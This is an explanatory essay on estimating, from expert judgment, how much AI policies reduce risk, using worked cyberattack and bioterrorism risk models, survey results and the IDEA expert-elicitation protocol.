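# Putting numbers on how much an AI policy reduces risk when the effect is a matter of judgment

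## What it means to put a number on a policy's effect

Governments and companies can reduce the dangers of AI by, for example, testing models before release, restricting who may use them, demanding better security from likely targets of attack, or making developers pay for damage. Analysts compare such measures by estimating how much each would lower the likelihood or size of some harm. For the most severe harms from AI, hardly anyone has observed that effect, so the estimate usually comes from judgment.

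A policy option is a rule or measure that someone could adopt. Its effect only makes sense when compared with a stated alternative, which is often carrying on as before.

### A risk model and where a policy fits into it

A risk model is a formula or simulation that computes the likelihood or expected size of a harm from several quantities, called parameters. Suppose criminals use AI to make 200 attempts a year to break into companies' computer systems, each attempt has a 5% chance of success, and each success costs the victim $10 million. The expected result is ten successful attacks and $100 million in losses a year, where "expected" means the average over many years under the same conditions.

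Working models have the same structure but more parts. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) multiplies how often someone starts a harmful chain of events, the probability that the chain runs to its end, and the resulting harm. For deliberate misuse, it splits the frequency into the number of attackers and the number of attempts each one makes, because AI may both attract new criminals and let existing ones work faster. It also splits the probability of success into steps that an attacker must complete in sequence. The 5% above might be the product of a 25% chance of getting into the network, a 50% chance of then running malicious software there, and a 40% chance of then extracting a payment.

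A policy is represented in such a model only as a change to a parameter. Suppose a security rule lowers the chance of success from 5% to 4%. The expected loss falls to 200 × 0.04 × $10 million, or $80 million a year. The values without the rule are the baseline, and the change the rule causes is the policy effect. (Murray and colleagues use "baseline" for a world in which attackers have no AI. For comparing policies, the baseline is the world with AI but without the policy.) A policy effect is a judged effect if its size comes from someone's judgment rather than from measurement. An effect has parts, such as how many companies obey the rule.

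### Relative and absolute reduction

The rule lowers the chance of success from 5% to 4%, an absolute reduction of one percentage point and a relative reduction of one fifth. The two are easy to mix up. "A 1% reduction" could mean a fall from 5% to 4%, worth $20 million a year, or a fall from 5% to 4.95%, worth $1 million a year.

When parameters are simply multiplied together, cutting any one of them by 20% cuts the expected loss by 20%, whatever the baseline. This makes relative reductions convenient, so a policy effect without a further label means a relative reduction. The money saved still depends on the baseline. With 20 attempts a year instead of 200, the same rule saves $2 million.

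A policy's effect is harder to quantify when it is a change in the probability of a single catastrophe. In a worked example from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, AI development at full speed carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. The chance falls to about 40% under a "safety-case regime", where outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a paper on international agreements to restrain AI, uses both numbers and describes them as judgments. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) also runs the case with a baseline of 25%, which the regime reduces to 10%.

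The first pair of numbers, 75% and 40%, is a relative reduction of 47%, and the second, 25% and 10%, is a reduction of 60%. The paper treats the regime as equally strong in both cases because it cuts the cumulative hazard, H, by the same proportion. H measures danger added up over time and relates to the probability of catastrophe, P, by H = −ln(1 − P). Going from 75% to 40% lowers H from 1.39 to 0.51, a cut of about 63%. The same cut applied to a 25% risk lowers H from 0.29 to 0.11, which is a probability of about 10%. The answer would have been 13% if the paper had applied the 47% reduction to the probability instead. Choosing which reduction to hold fixed is a judgment about how the policy works, and it is easy to make without noticing.

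### Luck and ignorance

Even if we knew that the chance of success was exactly 5%, the number of successful attacks would vary from year to year by luck. If the 200 attempts are independent, the count falls between 5 and 15 in more than nine years out of ten. Insurers' standard model for this kind of variation is the compound Poisson process, in which a random number of events each cause a random loss. *Dark Speculation* (2025), a paper on analysing the risks of the most advanced AI, also starts from this model.

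But nobody knows that the chance is 5%. It might be 2% or 10%, and research could reduce that uncertainty, though it can't remove luck. People express this kind of uncertainty with a credible interval, which is a range that someone believes contains the true value with a stated probability. Murray and colleagues give one for the chance that a ransomware group that has got into a small company's network manages to run its software there. Their best guess is 50%, and their 90% credible interval is 20% to 90%. A remark next to the interval reads "source material is weak".

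A distribution describes someone's belief about a parameter more fully than an interval does, because it shows how the probability spreads over all the values the parameter could take. Monte Carlo simulation uses the parameters' distributions to estimate the distribution of the loss. A computer draws one value for each parameter at random from its distribution, calculates the loss, records it and repeats. One draw might be 170 attempts, a 7% chance of success and $8 million per success, for a loss of $95 million. The next might be 260 attempts, 3% and $22 million, for $172 million. After thousands of draws, the middle 90% of the recorded losses is a 90% credible interval for the result.

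Such an interval covers only the uncertainty included in the draws. In Murray and colleagues' simulation, the spread comes entirely from uncertainty about the parameters, not from chance. The result is therefore a range for the average yearly loss, and the loss in one bad year can fall well outside it.

### Why measurements are scarce

Adopting a policy and observing the results mostly fails to show its effect on severe AI risks, and the first reason is that there are too few events to count. Suppose the security rule lowers an attack's chance of success from 5% to 4% and nothing else changes. Successful attacks drop from ten a year to eight on average, but luck alone typically moves the yearly count by about three. To have an 80% chance of telling the rule's effect from luck, by the usual statistical standard, an analyst would need about 34 years of records before the rule and another 34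 after it. For a harm that happens once a decade, detecting the same one-fifth reduction would take about 3,500 years of records on each side.

The severe harms are also the rare ones. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes historical data as sparse or absent, particularly for unlikely but very harmful events. Murray and colleagues point out that the lack of recent attacks with biological weapons still puts an upper limit on how frequent such attacks can be. That limit helps estimate the baseline risk, but not how much a policy would change it.

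The policies are also new. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, concludes that it is too early to assess in detail how laws such as the European Union's AI Act, a South Korean framework law and California's law on transparency for advanced AI will affect actual risk. Evidence on AI companies' measures is limited too, partly because of a lack of incident reporting. An earlier update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) notes that the effectiveness of current measures varies over time and between applications, so even a good measurement may not hold later or for a different application.

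We also have no second world without the policy to compare with ours, the way a medical trial compares treated patients with untreated ones. Comparing the years before and after the policy is a poor substitute, because other things change too. Suppose a rule lowers losses by a fifth, as intended, but attempts rise from 200 to 300 a year for unrelated reasons. Losses go from $100 million to $120 million, so the rule looks harmful, even though losses would have reached $150 million without it. *Fostering the Ecosystem of AI for Social Impact* (2025), which concerns organisations that adopt AI tools, recommends at least extending the old trend forward and comparing the outcome with that. This helps when the old trend would have continued without the policy.

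With AI, conditions probably wouldn't have stayed the same. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* observes that the best systems improve from month to month while major laws take years. Murray and colleagues face this problem when they consider checking their own model against data on real cyberattacks, because AI capability and the attack figures change together, which makes it hard to tell what caused a change. Attackers also learn. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of phishing, where attackers can use what they learned from a hundred failed attempts in the next one. A defence that worked in January may therefore not work in December. It also means the attempts aren't independent, so even the figure of 34 years above is optimistic.

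Researchers can measure some of what goes into an estimate of a policy's effect. Uplift studies, for example, compare how well people do a task with and without help from AI. Murray and colleagues consider such studies, together with expert attempts to provoke harmful behaviour from a model, the most comprehensive evidence available, but also expensive and quickly out of date. An uplift study measures how much AI adds to an attacker's ability, but someone still has to judge how much of that a given law would take away.

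### False precision

False precision means stating a figure more exactly, or with a narrower range, than the evidence supports. People use the phrase for three different faults, and fixing one does not fix the others.

The most visible problem is too many digits. "The rule lowers successful attacks by 19.7%" is too precise if the expert who supplied the figure would have been just as happy with 15% or 25%. Extra digits can be appropriate inside a calculation. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* has a parameter of 0.086116, which its author chose so that the model reproduces the AI Futures Project's "about 40 percent". Another researcher needs those digits to repeat the calculation, and the paper labels the 40% as a judgment. Such a number becomes misleading when someone copies it into a summary without the label. Rounding can also hide important differences, since a 2% risk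 is twice a 1% risk. Murray and colleagues, who use language models as additional estimators, instruct the models to avoid round increments and words like "roughly".

Too narrow a range does more damage than excess digits and is harder to spot, because an estimate can be too narrow without having any excess digits. If an honest range for the security rule is 0% to 50%, the rule could save anywhere from nothing to $50 million a year. A reader who sees only "about 20%, and surely between 18% and 22%" will plan for $20 million. Ziosi and colleagues warn that numerical scores can compress uncertainty in this way, especially when people use them to compare unlike fields or allocate resources.

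Then there is silence about whether the model itself is right. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that an expert who calculates a probability is really giving the probability on the assumption that the argument is watertight. Write X for the disaster and A for "the argument is sound". Then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

The calculation gives only P(X | A), the probability of disaster if the argument is sound. Suppose that is one in a billion. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster if it is, the probability of disaster from that second possibility is one in a million, a thousand times the calculated figure. Ord and colleagues used the safety calculations for the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, as their test case.

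For policies, the flaw is usually more ordinary. The running example assumes that criminals whom the rule stops will give up. If there is a one-in-four chance that they all turn to companies outside the rule and do the same damage there, the average effect is 15%, not 20%. Estimating the 5% more carefully would not reveal this. Touzet and colleagues make the same distinction in statistical terms. More data reduces the error from small samples, but not the error from a formula that simplifies the world wrongly. *Don't know, can't know* (2011) sorts uncertainties into five levels, three within the model (the event, the parameters and the choice of model) and two outside it. A Monte Carlo range normally covers the first two at most.

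### Why people want the figure anyway

Any decision about a policy, including doing nothing, implies a judgment about its effect, even if nobody writes down a number. Suppose the security rule costs companies $15 million a year. A government that rejects it as too expensive is acting as if it would prevent less than $15 million in losses, which in the running example means an effect below 15%. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), an essay that compares AI with the *Challenger* space shuttle disaster, notes that the shuttle's engineers had no large statistical trials to draw on either. It argues that when a choice is unavoidable, imprecise and contested probabilities from experts are all there is to go on. The UN (2026), presenting the first report of its scientific panel on AI, described governments as already making consequential decisions under great uncertainty.

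Not everyone agrees that a policy's effect should be expressed as a number, and Touzet and colleagues, who favour numbers, caution that people give precise-looking ones too much weight. Experts do put numbers on the risks themselves. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts over several rounds, and the panel put the probability of a catastrophic outcome between 2025 and 2030 above 10% for 18 of 24 AI risks. A catastrophic outcome meant, for instance, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

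Figures for how much a policy would reduce such risks are harder to find. Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026), in *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, asked 24 American experts how desirable and feasible they considered 11 categories of legal and policy measures. The experts most favored voluntary safety standards and incentives to find and disclose risks, and least favored mandatory audits and other strict rules. These judgments don't measure how much each category would reduce risk, so they can't be used to change the 5% in a risk model to 4%.

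## From the text of a policy to a change in a parameter

To change a number in a risk model, an analyst has to know which parameter a policy affects and by how much. Much of this depends on details of the policy's text, such as who has to do what, when the requirement takes effect, and who enforces it.

In the running example, an invented rule requires companies that offer the AI tools most capable of breaking into computer systems to check a customer's identity before giving access. The rule mainly reduces the number of attempts, 200 a year in the baseline, because some criminals will refuse to identify themselves and give up. An expert on identity fraud might judge that a well-run check stops half the criminals who face one. Putting that 50% into the model would cut attempts to 100 a year and overstate the rule's effect, because many criminals will never face a well-run check, and some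 of those who do will go elsewhere.

### Four parts of an effect

An analyst can allow for this by splitting the effect into coverage, compliance, efficacy and displacement.

Coverage is the share of the baseline attempts that rely on a tool the rule applies to. Say it is 80%, because the remaining attempts use tools from countries without such a rule, or no advanced tool at all. Compliance is the share of the covered attempts that would meet a company that really carries out the checks, say 90%. Efficacy is the share of attempts that a well-run check stops, which is the expert's 50%. (The other half get through, for instance with stolen identities.) Displacement is the share of the stopped attempts that criminals go on to make by a route outside the rule, say 25%. The policy effect is then

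coverage × compliance × efficacy × (1 − displacement) = 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.5 × (1 − 0.25) = 27%.

Of the 200 attempts, 160 rely on a covered tool, and 144 of those meet a working check, which stops 72 of them. Criminals make 18 of those 72 by another route, so the policy prevents 54 attempts and 146 remain. The expected loss falls from $100 million to $73 million, not to the $50 million we would get by applying the check's 50% efficacy to all 200 attempts.

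Someone else could reasonably pick other values:

| Part | Low | Central | High | Effect if only this part varies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.95 | 20% to 32% |
| Compliance | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 21% to 29% |
| Efficacy | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 11% to 43% |
| Displacement | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.1 | 18% to 32% |
| **Policy effect** | **4%** | **27%** | **65%** | |

"Low" and "high" refer to the effect, so the low column has the most displacement. The effect is 4% only if all four parts turn out badly and 65% only if all four go well, so drawing the parts at random gives few results near either end. Efficacy makes the most difference here, but even if it were exactly 50%, the other three parts could put the effect anywhere from about 10% to about 40%.

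The multiplication only works if each part is a share of what the previous one leaves. The expert on identity fraud has to estimate what share of criminals a check stops when a company runs it properly. If her 50% already allows for careless companies, multiplying it by 90% counts them twice.

The shares must also be shares of attempts, not of companies. If nine out of ten companies comply, compliance is 90% only if criminals use all ten equally. If criminals respond to the rule by moving to the tenth company, that move can be counted under compliance or displacement, but not both. A simple convention is to base coverage and compliance on where the attempts would have come from without the rule, and to count every later move as displacement.

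### Where the criminals go

Displacement depends on what else is available, and for AI tools the obvious alternative is an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download and run. A rule that covers only companies selling access online doesn't apply to these models. Even if the rule covers them, nobody checks the identity of a person who copies the files from a friend. The safeguards on open-weight models are also much easier to remove, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. A user can train the model further on harmful tasks, delete the code that blocks such tasks, or undo the developer's safety training.

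These models are slightly less capable than the best closed ones. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) put them less than a year behind, with the gap shrinking. By October 2026 the gap in cybersecurity was six to seven months, according to *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* by the research group Epoch AI. A figure for displacement therefore needs a date, because criminals who have no substitute for a new tool in January may have a free one by August.

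If the rule always applies to the newest tools, displaced criminals come back with somewhat older ones. If this halves their chance of success, the 18 displaced attempts do as much damage as 9 ordinary ones, and losses fall by about 31% instead of 27%.

Another correction instead lowers the estimated benefit. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that many users lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards, and that the worry is highly motivated attackers. The criminals who give up at an identity check are therefore likely to be the less capable ones. If the 54 attempts the rule prevents would have succeeded only 2.5% of the time, it prevents $13.5 million in losses, half of what the simple calculation gives. The 27% is still the correct reduction in attempts, but to find the reduction in harm, an analyst has to estimate what kind of attacker the rule stops.

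### What the product misses

The identity rule could change other parameters too. A company that knows who its customers are can permanently ban an attacker when it notices an attack in progress. Suppose this lowers the chance of success from 5% to 4.5%, a relative reduction of 10%. The total reduction is then 1 − 0.73 × 0.9, or about 34%. Adding 27% and 10% would give 37%, which is slightly too high because the second reduction applies only to the attempts that remain.

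The rule could also make some things worse, which an analyst who asks only how much it helps will miss. Companies' own security staff use the same tools to find weaknesses before criminals do, and the checks may slow them down. If attacks then succeed 5.5% of the time instead of 5%, the expected loss is about $80 million and the rule's effect shrinks from 27% to 20%. At a success rate of 6.85%, the rule no longer reduces the expected loss at all. Displacement can also do harm, because AI companies can't monitor criminals who switch to downloaded models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that malicious users may study open-weight models to find weaknesses in similar closed ones.

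A policy's effect also depends on which other policies are in place. Suppose a government adopts the identity rule alongside the security rule from the earlier example, which lowers losses by 20%. If the two work independently, the combined effect is 1 − 0.73 × 0.8, or about 42%. But both probably stop amateurs more than professionals, so they may prevent many of the same losses. The combined effect could be as low as 27%, if the identity rule already prevents every loss that the security rule would, or as high as 47%, if the two prevent entirely different losses. Murray and colleagues note a similar problem with safety cases, which are structured arguments that an AI system is safe. Simple ways of combining the arguments often assume that they are independent, which is doubtful.

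Policies can strengthen each other too. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* mentions evidence that removing harmful topics from training data protects open-weight models against misuse more robustly. If a second rule required this and cut displacement from 25% to 5%, the identity rule's effect would rise from 27% to 34%. On its own, the filtering rule might do very little, since without identity checks few criminals would use a weaker downloadable model. Two experts who each judge one rule in isolation would miss this interaction, so it is better to ask about the whole package.

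### One policy, three groups of attackers

An analyst can enter an effect like this only if the risk model is fine enough to register it. Murray and colleagues describe an approach by Wisakanto and colleagues that sorts likelihoods into bands spanning orders of magnitude. If each band covers a factor of ten, a policy that lowers a risk by 27% leaves it in the same band about six times out of seven. Finer models register such a change, but they also have more parameters where the analyst could enter it, which makes it easier to choose the wrong one.

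Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, published by the research organisation GovAI, models the risk that an individual or a group of up to five people engineers a virus and causes an epidemic with more than 10,000 deaths. The model multiplies six parameters:

- the number of people with the relevant education and enough money
- the share of them who could succeed in a laboratory
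- the share of those who would also get past practical obstacles and avoid detection
- the share who would try in a given year
- the chance that a release turns into an epidemic
- the number of deaths if it does

The first four differ between people with doctorates in laboratory biology, people with bachelor's degrees in science or engineering, and everyone else. Righetti compares a baseline with a hypothetical future in which AI helps with both laboratory work and planning. For example, an extra 10% of science graduates could succeed in the laboratory in that future. Six subject experts and five "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate forecasting) then reviewed the model and gave their own figures. The table shows central estimates with 90% credible intervals. For the reviewers, it uses the median answer.

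| | Baseline | With AI help |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of an epidemic, Righetti | 0.15% (0.02% to 1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15% to 13%) |
| Yearly chance of an epidemic, reviewers | 0.1% (0.01% to 1%) | 0.6% (0.1% to 3.3%) |
| Expected deaths a year, Righetti | 2,000 (146 to 35,000) | 14,000 (1,200 to 305,000) |
| Expected deaths a year, reviewers | 2,000 (100 to 68,000) | 8,000 (550 to 250,000) |

The reviewers had read a draft of the reasoning before they answered, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Individual answers varied a lot, and on several parameters some reviewers' ranges did not overlap.

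Righetti deliberately leaves new safeguards out of all the figures with AI help, so that decision-makers can see what safeguards might be worth. He mentions several that he thinks could lower the risk substantially, including filtered training data and restricted access to models, but he doesn't say by how much. His figures give something closer to an upper limit. By his estimate, a policy that only undoes AI's contribution can prevent at most 12,000 expected deaths a year, which he values at about $100 billion. By the reviewers' estimate, it can prevent at most 6,000.

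To get a policy effect, someone has to change a parameter. Suppose a policy raises the share of attackers who are stopped from 33% to 60%. The share who get through falls from 67% to 40%, a relative reduction of 40%. If nothing else changes, the risk from those attackers also falls by 40%. (The share stopped nearly doubles, but the model multiplies by the share who get through.)

That 33% fits only the biologists with doctorates. Righetti's summary table lists 67%, 33% and 33% as the shares of the three groups who "would still be caught or stopped", but his detailed estimates show that these are roughly the shares who succeed (65% of the biologists and 26% of each of the other two groups). In the model, about three quarters of the science graduates are stopped today, not the third that the table's label implies, so a policy that stops 60% of attackers would add nothing for that group.

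The policy's effect on the whole risk therefore depends on how much of that risk comes from the biologists. If we multiply Righetti's central estimates for each group, the biologists account for about 74% of the baseline risk but only 21% of the risk with AI help. Their share falls because AI help only doubles their laboratory success, from 20% to 40%, while it raises that of the far more numerous science graduates from 1% to 11%. The policy that cuts the biologists' risk by 40% therefore cuts the total by about 30% in the baseline and about 9% with AI help, but it prevents roughly 600 deaths a year in the baseline and 1,200 with AI help. With AI help, the policy looks much weaker if the analyst reports the relative reduction and twice as valuable if the analyst reports the absolute reduction.

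Some reviewers doubted that anyone could estimate this parameter separately. One wrote that success in the laboratory and success outside it are "too intertwined". Another was "unconvinced about how useful it is as a parameter to estimate", and four more raised the same point. As with other conditional shares, it's hard to imagine only people who have already succeeded at one step and judge how they would do at the next.

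### When parameters move together

Righetti also raised two parameters, separately and together, for science graduates only. With laboratory success at 10% and the rest at baseline, the model gives fewer than 10,000 expected deaths a year. If instead one graduate in a million tries each year, it gives fewer than 33,000. With both changes, it gives more than 100,000.

In that last case, a policy that returned laboratory success to its baseline would prevent more than two thirds of the deaths, and one that returned willingness to its baseline would prevent more than nine tenths. Both figures are correct, but they can't be added because the two policies would prevent some of the same deaths. The effect of each policy also depends on whether the other is already in place.

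The two parameters probably influence each other as well. Righetti assumes that AI help doubles the share of graduates who try, because people are more willing to attempt something they expect to work. If he is right, a policy that takes the help away lowers both. Returning laboratory success from 11% to 1% cuts the graduates' risk by 91%. Halving their willingness as well brings the cut to 95%, leaving about half as much risk as the first change alone. One reviewer considered raising willingness in this way but judged it "too speculative", and two others had similar doubts. People who disagree about how AI changes behaviour will therefore also disagree about how much the policy reduces risk.

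Some policies mainly slow attackers down, and time is not among the six parameters. Righetti does estimate how long people persist, as a step towards laboratory success. Of those willing to spend a month, he expects 32% to continue for three months and 16% for six. On these numbers, a policy that stretches three months of work to six would halve the number of people who finish. Experts and forecasters in a separate survey expected persistence to fall from about 35% at three months to 15% at six, a cut of 57%. The closeness of the two results is a little misleading, since Righetti's credible interval for the six-month figure runs from 7% to 40%.

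People who lose patience may still be dangerous. Righetti thinks many would stop because easier kinds of attack exist. The model counts only epidemics, so it treats a switch to another kind of violence as a complete success for the policy.

### Policies that nobody has specified

All of these calculations assume that everyone knows what the policy is. Experts often have to judge something much vaguer.

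The MIT-led survey of 272 experts, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked for the probability of a catastrophic outcome under two scenarios. In "Business as Usual", governments and organisations continue as they are, without further measures specific to AI. In "Pragmatic Mitigations", they make "pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to address AI risks", according to the project's web page, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*. The survey did not give the experts a list of measures.

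The experts' average probability for dangerous capabilities, meaning AI abilities that could cause mass harm, fell from 21.5% to about 12%. For competitive dynamics, where developers or states race each other and release unsafe systems, it fell from 16.6% to about 7%. Expected severity fell by a statistically significant amount for all 24 risks. MIT reports that five risks stayed above 10% even with mitigations, so the experts clearly believe that sensible measures would help but would not be enough.

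The figures imply a relative reduction of about 44% for dangerous capabilities and 58% for competitive dynamics, but these reductions are hard to attribute to any particular policy. The researchers acknowledge that experts may have imagined different packages of policies, which adds noise to the comparison. One expert may have pictured voluntary testing by a few large companies, and another a licensing law with inspectors.

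The four-part breakdown gives an idea of how much estimates can differ when experts imagine different versions of a policy. Suppose two experts agree that a safeguard works half the time and that a quarter of what it stops comes back. One imagines a patchy scheme with 60% coverage and 70% compliance, the other a strict one with 95% for both. They will report effects of 16% and 34%. Their answers differ only because they are judging different policies, and the average of 25% is neither expert's estimate of any policy.

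The baseline is vague as well. If a government has already passed a law that takes effect next year, one expert may count it as business as usual and another as a mitigation. The second expert would then report a larger effect.

The researchers deliberately kept the wording short. They feared that something more specific, such as a percentage of GDP spent on mitigation, would anchor the experts on numbers whose practical meaning is unclear even to specialists. This is a fair concern, and a separate package of measures for each of 24 risks would have made a long survey much longer. A brief scenario may also be good enough for ranking risks, which was their aim. But they could still have described in words what companies would have to do and who would enforce it, without giving a spending figure.

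A second problem would remain even if all the experts had pictured the same policies. The largest falls, in percentage points, were mostly in the risks that started highest. Experts may think those risks are easier to reduce, or that work on them has already begun. The pattern may also be arithmetic, since the same relative reduction takes more points off a higher risk. The researchers say their design cannot distinguish these explanations. They did not ask which mitigations would work or how easily each risk could be reduced, and they suggest a separate study for that.

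Using relative reductions removes some of the arithmetic effect, but the comparison is still unreliable. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so the 44% and the 58% come from partly different people, who may have had different measures in mind for each risk. A user of the survey's website could easily overlook this. On MIT's *AI Priority Risk View* page, the project says it ranks the risks by how much mitigations reduce their average severity. The paper doesn't support using that ranking as a guide to where policy would do the most good, although it looks like one.

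An estimate of a policy's effect is more useful when the policy's measures are named. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 general forecasters estimated the risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The median expert put it at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if AI reached certain capabilities. According to a summary of the study, *Forecasting Biosecurity Risks from LLMs*, the experts' forecasts fell back close to 0.3% when they were asked about specific measures, including mandatory screening of orders for synthetic genetic material and safeguards on AI models. A full return from 1.5% to 0.3% would be a relative reduction of 80%. That may be too optimistic, but a critic can at least examine the coverage, compliance and displacement of a screening law, which would be impossible if the policy were described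 only as "pragmatic, cost-effective efforts".

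## Asking experts for the size of the effect and combining their answers

Once an analyst has split a policy's effect into parts, someone has to supply a number for each part. Elicitation is a structured procedure for getting these numbers from experts, along with how uncertain the experts are. It is slower but more careful than calling an acquaintance who knows about identity fraud and writing down what she says. Elicitation can't supply knowledge that nobody has, but a good procedure can prevent some well-known errors, such as overconfidence and going along with whoever speaks first.

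### The IDEA protocol

The IDEA protocol is named after its steps: investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate. Experts first answer alone. They then see one another's answers, discuss them and answer again in private. An analyst combines the second answers. *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, by Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, explains the protocol to conservation scientists, who often have to act before they have data.

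The guide suggests finding 10 to 20 experts who understand the questions and differ in background and speciality, so that they don't all make the same mistake. For the identity rule from the earlier example, the group might include a fraud investigator, a criminologist, someone who handles account security at an AI company, and someone paid to break into networks with the owners' permission. The guide advises against relying on reputation to choose experts, because age, experience, publications and colleagues' recommendations are poor predictors of who will judge well.

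Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, tested the procedure by asking 76 people to forecast 14 quantities about Australia's Great Barrier Reef, such as wind speed, river discharge and the density of a coral-eating starfish. They later compared the answers with the measurements. Neither years of experience nor self-rated expertise predicted accuracy, and no colleague had recommended the best forecasters. Men were more overconfident than women. The men's 80% credible intervals contained the truth 61% of the time, compared with 81% for the women, whose intervals were slightly wider.

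The next step is to word the questions so that the experts all have the same crimes, companies and years in mind. "How much would identity checks reduce AI-enabled crime?" is a bad question because it specifies none of these, so each expert may think of different ones. A better question might be: "Consider 100 attempts in 2028 in which a criminal would have used an AI tool covered by the rule to break into a company. Each criminal now faces a properly run identity check. How many of the 100 attempts does the check stop?" It asks for a count because people misread counts less often than percentages. It also describes something a researcher could in principle measure, for example by hiring people to try to get past the checks. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, consider such a thought experiment the best way to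 clarify what a question means.

Experts also anchor on numbers they have just seen. If the analyst mentions that a similar rule elsewhere cut fraud by 30%, their answers will probably be close to 30%. The guide therefore recommends holding back most background material until after the first round.

Each expert then gives four numbers for each question, in this order: the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and how confident she is that the truth lies between the lowest and the highest. The extremes come first because people who start with a best guess tend to stay close to it, and starting with the extremes makes them think about how the answer could turn out very low or very high. Confidence comes last to reduce overconfidence. People asked for a 90% interval usually make it too narrow, and they do better if they choose their own limits, state how sure they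 are, and let the analyst stretch the interval to 90%.

The guide stretches the limits in proportion. Suppose an expert's best guess for the effect of a policy is 20%, and she is 60% confident that the effect lies between 10% and 50%. To stretch this range to 90% confidence, the analyst multiplies the distance from the best guess to each limit by 90/60, or 1.5. The lower limit becomes 20 − 10 × 1.5 = 5% and the upper limit becomes 20 + 30 × 1.5 = 65%.

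If the stretched interval includes impossible values, the guide cuts them off. This works for a probability, which can't be negative, but a policy's effect can be negative if the policy increases the risk. If the expert's lower limit had been 5%, the stretched interval would have started at −2.5%. Cutting it off at zero would mean assuming for her that the rule can't increase the risk, so it would be better to ask her.

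(For a single event, such as a catastrophe before 2030, the protocol leaves out the confidence question. Few people can say how confident they are in their own probability.)

The experts then discuss their estimates, which is meant to expose misread questions and share evidence without groupthink. They are identified by code names, a facilitator asks what could make the answer very high or very low, and nobody has to agree with the others. In one group that estimated the starfish density, all but one person answered 0.5 or lower, and the remaining answer pulled the average up to 10.16. After the discussion, three people changed their answers and the average fell to 0.32. The true value was 0.14. The guide recommends discussing such an outlier instead of deleting it, because the person who gave it sometimes knows something the others don't.

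Experts then answer again in private, so that they can change their minds without deferring to anyone. In the reef study, 44 of the 58 people who stayed for the second round changed at least one best guess, and 36 of those 44 became more accurate. A typical group's 80% intervals contained the truth 69% of the time in the first round and 77% in the second. Six of the eight randomly assembled groups ended up more accurate than three quarters of the individuals. These results are good, but they are for quantities that scientists measure regularly, unlike the effects of AI laws.

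To use the answers in a simulation, an analyst has to turn each expert's numbers into a distribution. The protocol doesn't settle how, because it never defines "best guess", which could be the most likely value, the middle value or the average. The choice matters if the distribution is lopsided. Suppose an expert gives a best guess of 20% and the analyst fits a curve that runs from 0% to 80%. A common curve for this purpose, the PERT distribution, treats the best guess as the most likely value and has an average of

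(lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6 = (0 + 80 + 80) / 6 = 27%.

With $100 million of losses at stake, the model would convert the expert's "20%" into an average saving of $27 million. If she meant 20% as the average, the figure should have been $20 million.

### How SaferAI used it

The organisation SaferAI has applied the protocol to AI risk. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, object that AI companies' safety rules measure what a model can do but not the risk it creates, so nobody can tell how much a safeguard reduces the risk. Their alternative has six steps:

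1. Choose scenarios, each with a type of attacker, target and attack.
2. Build a risk model for each one.
3. Estimate every parameter for a world in which attackers get no real help from AI.
4. Choose tests of AI ability that could indicate how much help attackers would get.
5. Ask experts what each parameter would be if an AI system could pass a given test.
6. Combine the answers in a Monte Carlo simulation.

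They built nine models, with attackers ranging from amateurs who send phishing emails, through ransomware gangs and saboteurs of infrastructure, to states that spy on other states. Experts reviewed the baseline figures, and the methodology paper by Murray and colleagues describes a test of one reviewer. They sent him twelve probabilities, having falsified three of them and the reasons given for those three, and he objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the test involved only one reviewer and three false figures, and it is easier to spot a wrong figure than to produce a right one.

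Human experts supplied the figures for only one of the nine models, in which a ransomware gang attacks small companies, and language models supplied them for the rest. The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. This is a convenience sample, so the nine may not think like the 34 who didn't. Each expert had to give 50 best guesses, one for each of ten parameters at five levels of AI ability, with a range and written reasons for each guess, and then there was a second round. The guide to the protocol is written for remote studies with 20 to 30 questions.

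Some answers suggest fatigue or confusion. One expert gave a figure that was a third of the baseline for a parameter that AI was supposed to raise. Another gave the same answer at all five levels of ability. The experts also disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, than about probabilities, and their disagreement about quantities grew as the hypothetical AI became more capable. This may be partly because a probability can't exceed 100%, while a guess about the number of criminals has no upper limit.

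Murray and colleagues also checked whether the experts recognized when their answers were unusual. An expert whose best guess is far from the group's average ought to give a wider range. The correlation between that distance and the width of the range averaged 0.38, but it was 0.8 for one expert and 0.08, or almost no relationship, for another. The researchers advise against using the exact results for decisions at this stage.

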